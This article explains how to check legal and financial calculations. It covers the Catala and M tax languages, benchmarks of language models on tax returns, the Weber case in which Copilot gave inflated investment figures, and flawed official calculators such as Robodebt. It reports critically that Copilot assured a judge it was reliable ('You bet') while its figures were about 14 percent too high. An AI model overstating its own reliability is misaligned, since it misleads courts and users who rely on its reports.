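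Catala also handles exceptions the way statutes do. A statute often states a general rule in one place and the exceptions several pages later, while in an ordinary program the programmer has to merge them into one chain of conditions. Catala uses prioritized default logic, in which a general rule applies unless a higher-ranking exception does. Suppose paragraph 1 of an interest statute sets the rate at 9 percent, and paragraph 5 gives precedence to a rate agreed in writing. The programmer writes each rule beside its own paragraph and marks the second as an exception to the first. If the contract in our example had set 6 percent, the program would calculate $12,216.99. Catala's interpreter, the program that runs the code, has a tracing mode that prints which definition it applied to each value and where that definition is in the source document. The reader could then trace the 6 percent back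 to paragraph 5.

The 2021 paper also includes a machine-checked proof that Catala's method of translating its code into a simpler form is correct. The proof rules out one source of error, but it doesn't show whether the programmer understood paragraph 5. Catala depends on lawyers to check that. Its makers worked with legal professionals so that lawyers could review the code and certify it as correct, according to the package description, OCaml's *catala*. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an outside profile of the language, lists readability for non-experts as one of the makers' claims. A judge should probably also treat it as a claim until a lawyer in the case has read the code.

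The French income tax system is a much larger example in daily use. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) puts the tax code at about 3,500 pages. The tax authority, the DGFiP, has to apply it to calculate each household's tax. Since 1990 it has written the rules in M, its own small language of variable declarations and arithmetic. The DGFiP publishes these rules, and its *ir-calcul* contains those for income tax and the wealth tax on real estate.

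Published rules are of limited use to outsiders who cannot run them. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes how researchers reverse-engineered M and built Mlang, an open-source compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute). They also had to reconstruct the handwritten workarounds that the old system relied on, which were in another language, C. Mlang can turn the tax rules into Python, which many programmers can read. Another study, *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts*, used the published code to build a prototype in Z3, software that searches for inputs that satisfy given conditions. In principle, such a tool could look for a household whose tax rises by more than its income does, without waiting for a complaint.

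The researchers' GitHub repository has been read-only since 30 January 2026, and the authority now keeps the compiler in its own repository, DGFiP's *Mlang*. An expert who wants to recompute a French tax bill can therefore start from the official rules for the right year. But unlike Catala, M does not set each rule beside the article of law it implements, so the expert still has to match rules to articles. The researchers validated Mlang on the authority's private test cases, which an outsider cannot rerun. MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler* warns that there is no legal guarantee that the resulting code is correct.

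### A language model that does the sum in prose

Writing a program from a statute takes months, while a chatbot will answer in seconds and usually show some steps. For the interest claim, it might write that $80,000 at 9 percent is $7,200 a year, that this is $19.73 a day, and that 19.73 × 929 is $18,325.48. The total is correct, but the last step is wrong because 19.73 × 929 is $18,329.17. The model may have carried more decimals than it displayed or reached the total in some other way.

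Tax returns are harder to calculate than interest on one invoice. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025), who work at the tax software company Column Tax, tested language models on 51 invented federal returns. The returns came from the company's tests of its own calculation engine. Each model received all the information it needed and had to fill in the main form. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every evaluated line right in 32 percent of returns, or 52 percent if differences of up to $5 per line were allowed.

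It also got 81 percent of individual lines right. But most lines in a tax return depend on earlier ones, so one mistake can make everything below it wrong. A damages calculation works the same way. A court should therefore ask how often the final figure is right, since a system can get most steps right and still often get the total wrong.

One of the errors was only $3. Claude Opus 4 had to find the tax on $26,000 of taxable income for a head of household. It correctly added 10 percent of the first $16,550 and 12 percent of the remaining $9,450 to get $2,789. However, the official instructions require anyone with taxable income under $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792 for incomes from $26,000 up to $26,050. A checker would have found the error by asking which rule the line was based on, but not by redoing the arithmetic.

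Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar mistake about a health insurance credit for 2024. It correctly divided an income of $28,125 by a federal poverty line of $15,060 to get 186.75 percent, but $15,060 was the 2024 poverty line. The 2024 credit depends on the 2023 line, which was $14,580 for that return.

Newer models do better when they can search the web. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested models on TaxCalcBench returns under the rules for tax year 2025. Working in prose, OpenAI's GPT-6 completed 38 percent of returns without an error, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 40 percent. With web search, their scores rose to 66 and 64 percent. Search probably helped because some of the rules had changed recently, such as the cap on deductions for state and local taxes. If so, many of the failures came from out-of-date law, and an expert can reduce them by giving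 the model the current provisions (and keeping a copy of what she gave it).

### A language model that writes a program

A user can ask the model for a short program instead of the total, then run the program on a computer. For the interest claim, this takes about five lines: the principal, the rate, the two dates, the subtraction and the formula. The model still reads the facts and chooses the rule, but the computer does the arithmetic. Anyone can rerun the program later without access to the model, and its calculation stays the same even if the model writes a different program next time.

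In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) see the main advantage for an auditor as the guarantee that the program's steps are the ones that produced the answer, which a model's prose explanation does not provide.

Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves. Their software splits a tax form into cells, and a language model writes a small function for each cell from the official instructions. The software then runs the whole program on sample returns that people have already completed. In one version, the model gets general feedback and debugs the program as a whole. In the other, the software compares the results cell by cell, and the model rewrites only the functions that gave wrong values. The researchers then test the program on returns that were not used in the repairs. The table gives the percentage of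 returns with no errors.

| Model | Prose | Prose with web search | First program | After general debugging | After cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | not reported | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | not reported | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |

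Judging by the percentages, the prose answers covered about 50 returns and the programs about 40, but that mismatch can't explain all the differences in the results. The results also don't show that code is always better. Claude Opus 5.5's first program did worse than its prose answers with web search, and it did better only after the repairs. For most of these models, testing against returns with known answers seems to have mattered at least as much as the switch to code. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a program and runs it once, without that testing, gets only the benefit shown in the "First program" column.

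Debugging can also make a program less accurate. On returns for tax year 2024, GPT-6's first program was right every time, but after general debugging it was right 86 percent of the time.

A program can score 100 percent even if the tests don't cover all of it. The test returns for 2025 exercised only about 73 percent of the program's branches, which are the alternative paths it can take depending on the facts. If a taxpayer's circumstances lead down one of the other branches, nobody has checked the result.

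Jurayj and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, on 100 invented cases under nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. The models either answered directly or translated both the statute and the facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. If the Prolog program failed to run, the system gave no answer. With Prolog, OpenAI's o3 went from 56 correct answers to 75. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 76 to 53, but its wrong answers also fell, from 24 to 13, because it gave no answer in 34 cases. A court may accept fewer answers in exchange for fewer errors, since a missing figure is easy to notice and a wrong one can end up in the judgment. But GPT-5's accuracy on the cases it did answer rose only slightly, from 76 percent without Prolog to 80 percent with it.

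The best results came when people had already translated the statute into a program by hand and the model only had to translate the facts from the case file, with five similar cases as examples. GPT-5 then got 86 cases right and 9 wrong. This method leaves interpreting the statute to people, who can answer questions about their interpretation.

These cases have been public since 2020, so some models may have seen them in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for this by asking models to pick the original wording of a case from among paraphrases. They estimated contamination at over 90 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. They also changed the numbers in the cases and in the statute. On yes-or-no questions that required a calculation, GPT-5's direct answers fell from 98 percent correct to 73 percent. When people had coded the statute and GPT-5 only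 translated the facts into Prolog, its score stayed at 95 percent. A real dispute is always a new case, so the scores on the changed versions better indicate what a court can expect.

### The errors that remain

Moving the arithmetic into code helps because a language model generates every digit as text and will eventually get one wrong in a long chain of sums. A processor multiplying 7,200 by 929 does not have this problem. Barbieri and colleagues isolated the effect in an investment study in which two frontier models had to place orders without paying unnecessary fees. With a plain prompt, the models' orders were valid in 60 and 53 percent of runs. Explaining the fee rules in words made almost no difference, but when ordinary software did the fee arithmetic and gave the models the results, validity rose to 100 and 99 percent. In the one remaining failure, a model broke an instruction unrelated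 to arithmetic by recommending an investment that the client already held.

Legal calculations leave more room for such errors because someone must first extract the facts from the documents. Kordjamshidi and colleagues found that on tax questions requiring no calculation, Gemini 3 Pro answered 92 percent correctly in prose but 80 percent through Prolog. Translating a story into formal facts can lose information that a direct reading keeps, and the program then applies its rules correctly to incomplete facts.

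Han and colleagues compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions with reference versions, proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. One of the seven looked for a field called "SpouseDOB", but the form's label was "SpouseDOB:", with a colon. The program ran without an error message but never found the spouse's date of birth, so a spouse born in 1956 did not get the exemption for people over 65. In the interest example, a program with a similar error would miss a part payment of $20,000 and charge interest on the full $80,000.

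Mistakes about a legal rule can also survive in code, which repeats them every time it runs. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 got every return with a refund wrong because one function, the one for the refund line, was faulty. The reference code also had a mistake. It gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the instructions set $200,000. Official calculators have had errors of this kind too. If a chatbot's program divides by 360, it will return $18,580.00 every time anyone runs it, and people may well take that consistency as confirmation that the answer is right.

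Code can also produce errors of any size. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what each system's errors would cost a taxpayer in overpaid tax and penalties. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the average was about $1,066 per case when the model answered directly and about $252,000 when it wrote Prolog programs. The margin of error on the second figure is larger than the figure, so a few absurd results probably account for most of it. A bookkeeper would have noticed them at once, but a program doesn't by itself check whether a tax bill is plausible.

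A checker who receives a program should spend little time on its multiplication and most of her time on the first two items of the trace, the inputs and the legal rules. She can also run the program on a period for which she already knows the answer. Simple interest on $80,000 at 9 percent from 1 March 2022 to 1 March 2023 should be exactly $7,200, but a program that counts actual days and divides by 360 returns $7,300. Over two years without a leap day, the interest should be $14,400, but a program that compounds annually returns $15,048. Neither test would reveal that someone had misread the date on the invoice, so she also has to check the invoice itself.

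## Recomputing a damages figure: the Copilot estimate in Matter of Weber

In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case, an expert checked his damages figures with a chatbot. The judge had no trace of the chatbot's calculation, but the inputs are public, so anyone can recompute the figure.

Michael Weber died in 2003 and left a trust for his son Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. The trust came to own a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas. Susan sold it for $485,000 in January 2022, and before then she made trips there partly for trust business and partly for holiday. Owen objected to her accounts. He argued that she should have sold the house years earlier and invested the money, and he hired an expert, Charles Ranson, to calculate the loss. Ranson assumed that a sale in 2004 would have left $250,000, and that the money would have gone into the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, which holds about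 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds.

Ranson testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot. According to Judge Schopf's decision, *In re Weber* (2024), Ranson could not recall his prompt, name the sources Copilot had relied on or explain how it arrives at an output. Schopf then used a court computer to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund on 31 December 2004 was worth on 31 January 2021, and it returned $949,070.97. On two other court computers, Copilot returned $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf wrote that these variations were not large, but that the existence of any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

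Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it generated a recommendation to have experts verify them. ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* takes its headline from this exchange. When he asked "are you reliable", however, the reply began "You bet." Both replies are weak evidence of whether the calculations were reliable, because a chatbot's remarks about its own accuracy are generated text, not a measurement.

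Schopf did not work out what the investment would really have been worth.

### What $250,000 became

A mutual fund publishes its total return for each year, which combines the change in the share price with the dividends, on the assumption that the investor reinvests them. To find the value after several years, one multiplies the starting sum by one plus each year's return:

value = 250,000 × (1 + return for 2005) × (1 + return for 2006) × … × (1 + return for 2020)

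The prompt did not specify a share class, and the fund has several, whose different costs give them slightly different returns. The table uses Investor Shares because Schopf's decision identifies the fund by their ticker symbol, VBINX. The returns for 2005 to 2019 come from Vanguard's 2009, 2014 and 2019 annual reports, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those for 2020 and 2021 come from Total Real Returns, a website whose figures for the earlier years are all within 0.05 percentage points of Vanguard's. The calculation carries unrounded values from year to year, and the table rounds them only for display.

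| Year | Total return (%) | Value on 31 December ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4.65 | 261,625 |
| 2006 | 11.02 | 290,456 |
| 2007 | 6.16 | 308,348 |
| 2008 | −22.21 | 239,864 |
| 2009 | 20.05 | 287,957 |
| 2010 | 13.13 | 325,766 |
| 2011 | 4.14 | 339,252 |
| 2012 | 11.33 | 377,689 |
| 2013 | 17.91 | 445,334 |
| 2014 | 9.84 | 489,154 |
| 2015 | 0.37 | 490,964 |
| 2016 | 8.63 | 533,335 |
| 2017 | 13.75 | 606,668 |
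| 2018 | −2.97 | 588,650 |
| 2019 | 21.67 | 716,211 |
| 2020 | 16.26 | 832,666 |
| 2021 | 14.08 | 949,906 |

Vanguard's own reports provide a check on the multiplication. In them, $10,000 invested at the end of 2004 grew to $19,568 in ten years, so $250,000 would have grown to $489,200. The table's figure is $46 lower because the published returns have only two decimals. For the ten years to the end of 2019, $10,000 grows to $24,872 in the table and $24,875 in Vanguard's figures.

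At the end of 2020, the investment was worth about $832,666. The annual returns do not cover January 2021, the last month in Schopf's question. But to reach even the lowest of Copilot's three answers, the fund would have had to gain almost 14 percent in that month, about as much as it gained in all of 2021, so all three answers were far too high.

| Copilot's answer | Compared with the end of 2020 | Compared with the end of 2021 |
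|---|---|---|
| $949,070.97 | $116,405 too high (14.0%) | $835 too low (0.1%) |
| $948,209.63 | $115,543 too high (13.9%) | $1,696 too low (0.2%) |
| About $951,000 | About $118,300 too high (14.2%) | About $1,100 too high (0.1%) |

The three answers were within about 0.3 percent of each other, but all were wrong by about 14 percent. Schopf's test, which ran the same prompt on several computers, could reveal the differences between the answers but not the error they shared. Copilot would have passed if all three computers had returned the same wrong figure, such as $949,070.97.

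Judging by the last column, Copilot may have calculated the value for the end of 2021, eleven months too late. An average growth rate of about 8.65 percent a year, applied to the right period, would also produce roughly $949,000. The fund's actual average from 2005 to 2020 was 7.81 percent, but Copilot could have found the higher rate on a page about some other period. The decision might also misprint the date that Schopf typed, since the house was sold in January 2022 and an end date a year earlier is a little odd. Someone with Copilot's intermediate values could quickly settle the question.

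Copilot's answers are still too high if the calculation uses Admiral Shares, which have lower costs. These were open to many long-standing or larger investors, so a trust might have qualified for them. With the Admiral returns in the same reports, and the 16.40 percent return for 2020 in Vanguard's fact sheet, the investment comes to about $848,863, and Copilot's answers exceed that by around 12 percent. The unstated choice of share class changes the result by about $16,200, more than five times the spread in the three computers' answers that troubled the judge.

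The recomputation also helps assess Schopf's criticism that Ranson's report appeared to leave out taxes and the fund's management fees and to rely on the raw percentage by which the fund had grown. If Ranson used published total returns, the fees were already accounted for, because Vanguard deducts the fund's running costs before it calculates the return. It does not deduct the taxes that an investor pays. If he used only the rise in the share price, from $19.45 at the end of 2004 to $39.23 at the end of 2019, he would have left out the dividends and reached $504,242 by then, about $212,000 below the table. The decision does not give his final figure, so readers can't tell which method he used. It mentions only that Copilot's number was different, so they also can't tell whether the cross-check roughly confirmed his result or contradicted it.

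### Why one prompt gave three answers

The most familiar cause of variation is the random choice of tokens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (jmason, 2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which calls variation from this source unsurprising. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. Developers using a programming interface can often set the temperature, but ordinary chat windows usually don't offer this setting.

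Different web sources are another possible cause. A chatbot that searches the web may find a fund page with returns up to last month on one computer and an old article on the next. Switching off the search removes this variation, but then the model has to produce sixteen annual returns from what it retained in training, which is little better. Pasting the returns into the prompt is better and also leaves a record of them.

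The answers can differ even at temperature 0 with identical inputs, because of how computers add. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it kept only three digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of these additions for every token.

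The order can depend on how many other people are using the service. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how batch size changes the way the software splits up long sums. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab identifies the varying load on the server, and so the varying batch size, as the primary reason nearly all such services give inconsistent results. Engineers had often blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argued in September 2025 that this was mostly not the problem.

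These rounding differences are far too small to change a total by $2,800 directly. But when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different word or digit.

To fix this, the company that runs the server has to replace the routines that do the sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published such routines, and LMSYS built them into SGLang, its software for running language models. An expert who uses a commercial chatbot can't fix the problem through the chat settings and can only ask whether the provider has done something similar.

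Schopf's decision does not identify which of these causes made the answers on his three computers differ. It gives his prompt, but not Copilot's version, its settings or the pages it retrieved, and it gives the third answer only approximately. The court's record of its own experiment therefore lacks most of the items that the previous section lists for a trace.

Removing all the variation would only have made Copilot repeat one answer, probably a wrong one. Reproducibility is still useful because an opposing party can investigate an answer that stays the same.

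### The faults that Copilot did not cause

Schopf rejected Ranson's figures before he discussed AI at all, and for reasons that would have applied equally to a calculation in pencil.

The start date was more than three years too early. Ranson began at the end of 2004, when the house still belonged to the father's estate. The court settled the estate's accounts on 25 January 2008, and Schopf held that the trust's responsibility for the house began on that day. Ranson had watched the whole hearing by video before he testified, and kept to his date anyway. The table shows how much depends on it. If the $250,000 goes in at the end of 2007, the nearest year-end to the correct date, it grows to only $675,102 by the end of 2020. That is $157,564 less than with Ranson's start date, a bigger error than Copilot's. (Start one year later, after the crash of 2008, and the result jumps to $867,852.)

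A trace that named a document for each input would have exposed this fault. The right document for the start date was either the 2008 decree or the deed of April 2008, and neither supports 2004. But the trust's own accounts listed the house with an apparent inventory date of 2004, and Ranson said he had relied on the accounts. A checker would therefore have needed to confirm both that the trace named a document and that it was the right one.

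Closing costs are a less clear case. Ranson reached his $250,000 by assuming a sale at book value and deducting an estimated $20,000 in closing costs. Closing costs on the actual sale in 2022 were $38,070, and Schopf took the error as a sign that Ranson did not know Bahamian property, which may be a little harsh. If Ranson had $250,000 left after deducting $20,000, he assumed a price of $270,000 and closing costs of 7.4 percent. The actual costs were 7.8 percent of the $485,000 sale price. At that rate, a $270,000 sale would have cost about $21,200, which is close to Ranson's estimate.

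Schopf's other criticism, that Ranson offered no basis for the $20,000, is harder to answer. A trace would have shown no source listed for the figure, and the opposing lawyer could have asked about it before the hearing. Even small errors in the starting figure matter, because each dollar becomes $3.33 by the end of 2020.

Ranson's supplemental report, a single page written in the middle of the hearing, also left out the $485,000 that the trust received for the house. The son's loss can't be the whole value of the imaginary investment, because the trust received money for the house it had kept. If the formula had been written out, a reader expecting "value of the investment minus proceeds of the house" would have noticed that the second half was missing. The amount to subtract also needs its own line, because the sale brought in $446,930 after closing costs, but Ranson's first report put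 the reinvested proceeds at $323,721.68.

A trace would have helped less with the choice of fund, because everyone could already see that Ranson had used the Vanguard fund. The question was whether he should have. Schopf thought the funds in which the trust had invested would have made a better comparison. Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, adds in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* that it relies on hindsight to say a trustee should have bought a fund whose returns are already known. Ranson, who charged $770 an hour and had earned at least $35,092.50, testified that the industry standard was a fuller analysis, based on some 216 investment statements, and that he had not done it because it cost too much.

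### Disclosure, a Frye hearing and Goldman's objection

Schopf held that lawyers have an affirmative duty to disclose the use of AI before introducing evidence it generated. The evidence should then go through a *Frye* hearing on general acceptance, with the scope set by the court. Ranson had insisted that experts on trusts generally accept the use of Copilot for drafting reports, but could not name a publication to support this. Schopf contrasted Ranson's evidence with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's courts accepted DNA software after a full *Frye* hearing.

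The ruling has limited authority. Schopf had already found that the trustee breached no duty and that Ranson's figures were unreliable, so the outcome did not depend on this ruling, and a Surrogate's Court does not bind other courts. The ruling also leaves a gap, because it covers evidence "generated by" AI and Ranson said he had used Copilot only for a cross-check. An expert who calculates damages in a spreadsheet and then asks a chatbot to confirm the figure could argue that the AI generated none of his evidence.

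Goldman objects to a special rule for AI and would have applied experts' ordinary duty to explain their method. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and one who asks a chatbot has to hand over the queries for the same reason. He also points out that a calculator would have been enough for this sum, without AI or even an expert.

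The recomputation mostly supports him. Finding the correct figure takes sixteen multiplications and a few public documents. A *Frye* hearing takes witnesses and perhaps days of argument, and it addresses a different question, whether the relevant field generally accepts the tool. Even if every trust accountant in New York accepted Copilot, $949,070.97 would still be some $116,000 too high.

The duty to disclose is easier to defend than the hearing. It adds only a sentence to the report, and without it the other side, and even the lawyers who hired the expert, may not know that there is a prompt to request. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a federal case in Utah in which an expert on medical billing used ChatGPT to help draft his report, which apparently contained many misquotations. The plaintiff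 who had hired him learned of the ChatGPT use at his deposition. The case was dismissed in September 2025, before the court had ruled on whether to exclude him. Many American courts now have standing orders on AI in court filings, and some of these require disclosure of its use in exhibits or pleadings.

Most of the later decisions that Dyer and colleagues collect concern invented citations rather than figures. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's whole declaration because it cited two nonexistent academic articles that GPT-4o had supplied. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, where the faulty citation linked to a real article, the court struck only one paragraph.

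The closest successor to *Weber* on computed figures is *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, which a federal court in Delaware decided in March 2025. The defendant's damages expert relied on scores from two commercial tools to value eight patents. One tool, Derwent, produced a "Combined Patent Impact" score, which was supposed to measure a patent's importance relative to others. The expert could not explain how Derwent calculated it. The judge was especially concerned because Derwent's machine learning had apparently also named the wrong owner for the patents in the case, a mistake that anyone could check.

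The expert did understand how the second tool, IPLytics, calculated a patent's competitive impact. But he gave all of its input factors equal weight without any reason to think that they contributed equally to a patent's value, or at all. One factor was the number of inventors listed on the patent, which the judge called a "dubious" indicator of value. The court excluded his testimony under the ordinary requirements of Rule 702, with no special rule for AI.

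## Checking the legal rule as well as the arithmetic

Recomputing the *Weber* figure exposed Copilot's mistake because nobody disputed the formula for the fund's growth. When a statute supplies the formula, a reviewer also needs to check that the program applies the statutory rule. If it doesn't, anyone who repeats the program's steps will get the same wrong figure.

Three official calculators ran for years with mistakes of this kind. One totalled the finances of divorcing couples in England and Wales, another set prison release dates in Washington State, and the third produced the Australian benefit debts known as Robodebt. A layperson could have redone each calculation by hand.

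### Form E and the missing debts

Divorcing spouses in England and Wales disclose their finances to each other and the court on Form E. The Matrimonial Causes Act 1973 requires the court to consider both what each spouse owns and what they have to pay, so the form's summary table should show net assets, meaning property minus debts. A calculator in the online form filled in this total, but in some versions it failed to deduct certain liabilities.

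Suppose a wife has £230,000 in property and savings and owes £45,000. Her net assets are £185,000, but a calculator that leaves out debts shows £230,000. If her husband has £185,000 and no debts, an equal split requires no payment. The faulty figures make her seem £45,000 richer than him, so an equal split would require her to pay him £22,500.

Junior justice minister Vara told Parliament in *Family Justice* (2016) that the faulty formula had been online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014 to mid-December 2015. Court staff reviewed 36,527 cases from those periods and found a wrong total in 3,638. Of these, 1,403 were still open, so staff could warn the judge. The ministry wrote to everyone in the other 2,235 cases and let them apply for free to change or set aside the court's order. It also switched off the calculator. The 3,638 wrong totals did not necessarily lead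 to wrong settlements, because the parties fill in Form E early and often dispute or replace its figures later.

Macks Solicitors (2016) reports that a family lawyer found the fault. The ministry learned of it on 10 December 2015 and put a corrected form online four days later. By then the faulty versions had been available for well over two years in total, even though the form itself listed the assets and debts. In the Post Office Horizon cases, by contrast, sub-postmasters struggled to get the records behind the figures used against them. In New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015), the family lawyer Kim Beatson said that practitioners tended not to use the ministry's version and would always check the sums. If so, the fault probably mattered most to people without lawyers, who had more reason to trust an official total.

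The fault disappeared in January 2012 and returned in April 2014, so someone may have reused an old file. A single saved test that included one debt would have caught it when it returned.

### Washington's release dates

Prisoners in Washington can shorten their sentences by behaving well and taking part in work or study. For most offences, state law caps this reduction at one third of the sentence. A judge may also add an enhancement, such as five years for using a firearm in a robbery, which the prisoner must serve in full.

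Many prisoners have spent months in a county jail before sentencing and earned credit there. In July 2002, in *In re King*, the state supreme court held that the Department of Corrections was wrongly denying jail credit to people with enhancements. It told the department to count their time in jail towards the base sentence, the part without the enhancement. The department changed its program, but the new version calculated the one third before subtracting the days served in jail.

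The Washington Governor's Office report *Department of Corrections* (2016), written by two outside lawyers, gives the example of a prisoner with a base sentence of 1,490 days who spent 138 days in jail and earned 69 days of credit there.

| | Lawful calculation | Program's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Days that can still earn credit | 1,490 − 138 − 69 = 1,283 | 1,490 − 69 = 1,421 |
| One third of those days | 427.67 | 473.67 |
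| Total credit, including 69 days from jail | 496.67 | 542.67 |
| Credit as a share of the base sentence | 33.3% | 36.4% |
| Days left to serve on the base sentence | 855.33 | 809.33 |

The prisoner leaves 46 days early, a third of the 138 days in jail, because those days earned credit twice, once from the jail and once from the prison. For a base sentence of B days, J days in jail and G days of jail credit, the lawful total is G + (B − J − G)/3. The program's total was G + (B − G)/3, which is J/3 too high.

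In this example, the investigators mistakenly give two figures for the time left under the faulty formula, 817.34 days in one sentence and 809.34 in the next. Readers can tell which is right because the text also shows the subtraction.

The department's staff sometimes calculated release dates by hand, but according to the Washington Governor's Office report, the results were as wrong as the computer's when they used the department's formula. The error came to light only in December 2012, when the father of a stabbing victim questioned why his son's attacker was due out so soon. The official accounts differ on who did the calculation that revealed it. According to the Washington State Department of Corrections' *Good time compliance timeline*, the family did, whereas the investigators credit the manager of the victim services program, who checked the date after the father called. The correct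 release date was 45 days later than the one on file.

The response was much worse than the original mistake. On 7 December 2012, an assistant attorney general advised the department to correct that one prisoner's date by hand and leave the others until someone had reprogrammed the system. She wrongly thought that the error gave extra credit only to people with short base sentences. The excess, J/3, does not depend on the base sentence, B, so everyone with an enhancement and time in jail gained. The excess was only more noticeable in short sentences because it was a larger share of them. She noted that the attacker was getting 58 percent credit, when the cap was a third.

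The programmer and tester estimated that the repair would take about 36 hours. The department's IT group postponed it 16 times and finished it on 12 January 2016. State lawyers had given better advice in 2002, when they told the department that it would probably need to calculate sentences by hand until it had reprogrammed the computers (Cornfield, 2016, *Internal review sheds light on role of AG in early release of prisoners*).

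The investigators counted 1,137 people released early between December 2011 and December 2015, and up to 2,176 before that, though perhaps a quarter of the earlier group had not left early, for example because they had lost credit for misbehaviour. Washington State Department of Corrections' *Good Time Compliance Computation Q&A* (2015) put the median early release at 49 days. Once the governor learned of the problem, the department began calculating release dates by hand. Jenkins (2016), in *Shopper's Guide Explanation To Washington Prison Release Error*, reported that more than 100 people had to go back to prison after the department had recalculated the first 1,500 sentences.

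About four years later the department discovered another fault, which affected people who had returned to prison after breaking the terms of their supervision. O'Sullivan and Brunner reported in *Corrections agency discovers sentence calculation problem* that at least a dozen had left too early or too late. Like the *King* cases, these sentences involved an interruption or a transfer. A test on someone who enters prison once and serves a single sentence would probably not have found either fault.

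### Robodebt and the 26 equal fortnights

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. For youth allowance, a benefit for students and young jobseekers, the law at the time counted income "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received". The High Court of Australia quotes the provision in full in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026).

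Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government looked for past overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with tax records. Those records gave a total from each employer, usually for a whole year. The system divided the total evenly over the fortnights of employment, so someone recorded as employed all year was treated as earning the same amount in each of 26 fortnights.

Suppose a casual worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. Her annual income is $13,000, so averaging gives her an income of $500 in every fortnight. She claims benefit only while she has no work, and correctly reports no income. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

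She was entitled to $500 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, and she received the full $6,500. The system counts $500 of income that she did not earn in each of those fortnights, which reduces her entitlement to 500 − 0.5 × (500 − 100), or $300. It therefore calculates an overpayment of $200 per fortnight and a total debt of $2,600, although she owes nothing.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes how the version in use in 2017 chose people to contact. That version multiplied a person's earnings for the year by the share of the year they had spent on benefit, then compared the result with the income they had reported. For this worker, the result would be half of $13,000, or $6,500. She had reported no income, so she would get a letter. Someone with the same job who stayed on benefit all year and reported every dollar would not get one, because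 both figures would be $13,000. The filter therefore tended to select people who had stopped claiming when they found work, which is what the benefit system is meant to encourage.

That document comes from the case of Deanna Amato, who earned $24,811 in the 2011–12 tax year. She became a full-time student in February 2012 and received Austudy, a benefit for older students, that autumn (March to May in Melbourne). Averaging spread her earnings for the year, including those from before she was a student, evenly at about $950 a fortnight. In 2017 the department wrote to an address she had left three years earlier. After two unanswered phone calls in February 2018, an officer applied the averaged figures.

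Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, gives the debt as $2,754, and the department seized her tax refund to put towards it. The debt included a 10 percent penalty, so the supposed overpayment was about $2,500 of the roughly $2,880 in benefits she had received by the end of June 2012. When the department later recalculated the debt from her actual fortnightly earnings, it came to $1.48, according to The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019).

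The Federal Court made orders in her favour on 27 November 2019. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the orders stated that nobody could properly have concluded that she owed the sum claimed. The government had conceded, so no judge had to decide a contested argument. But in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a class action, the court declared such debts invalid more generally where the decision relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person had probably earned a constant income. Averaging can therefore be acceptable for a worker with a steady wage, because it gives the right answer.

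The government admitted that it had claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. It had recovered $751 million from about 381,000 of them. It stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, cancelled the existing demands and repaid the money. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement with up to $475 million in compensation, on top of $112 million agreed in 2021.

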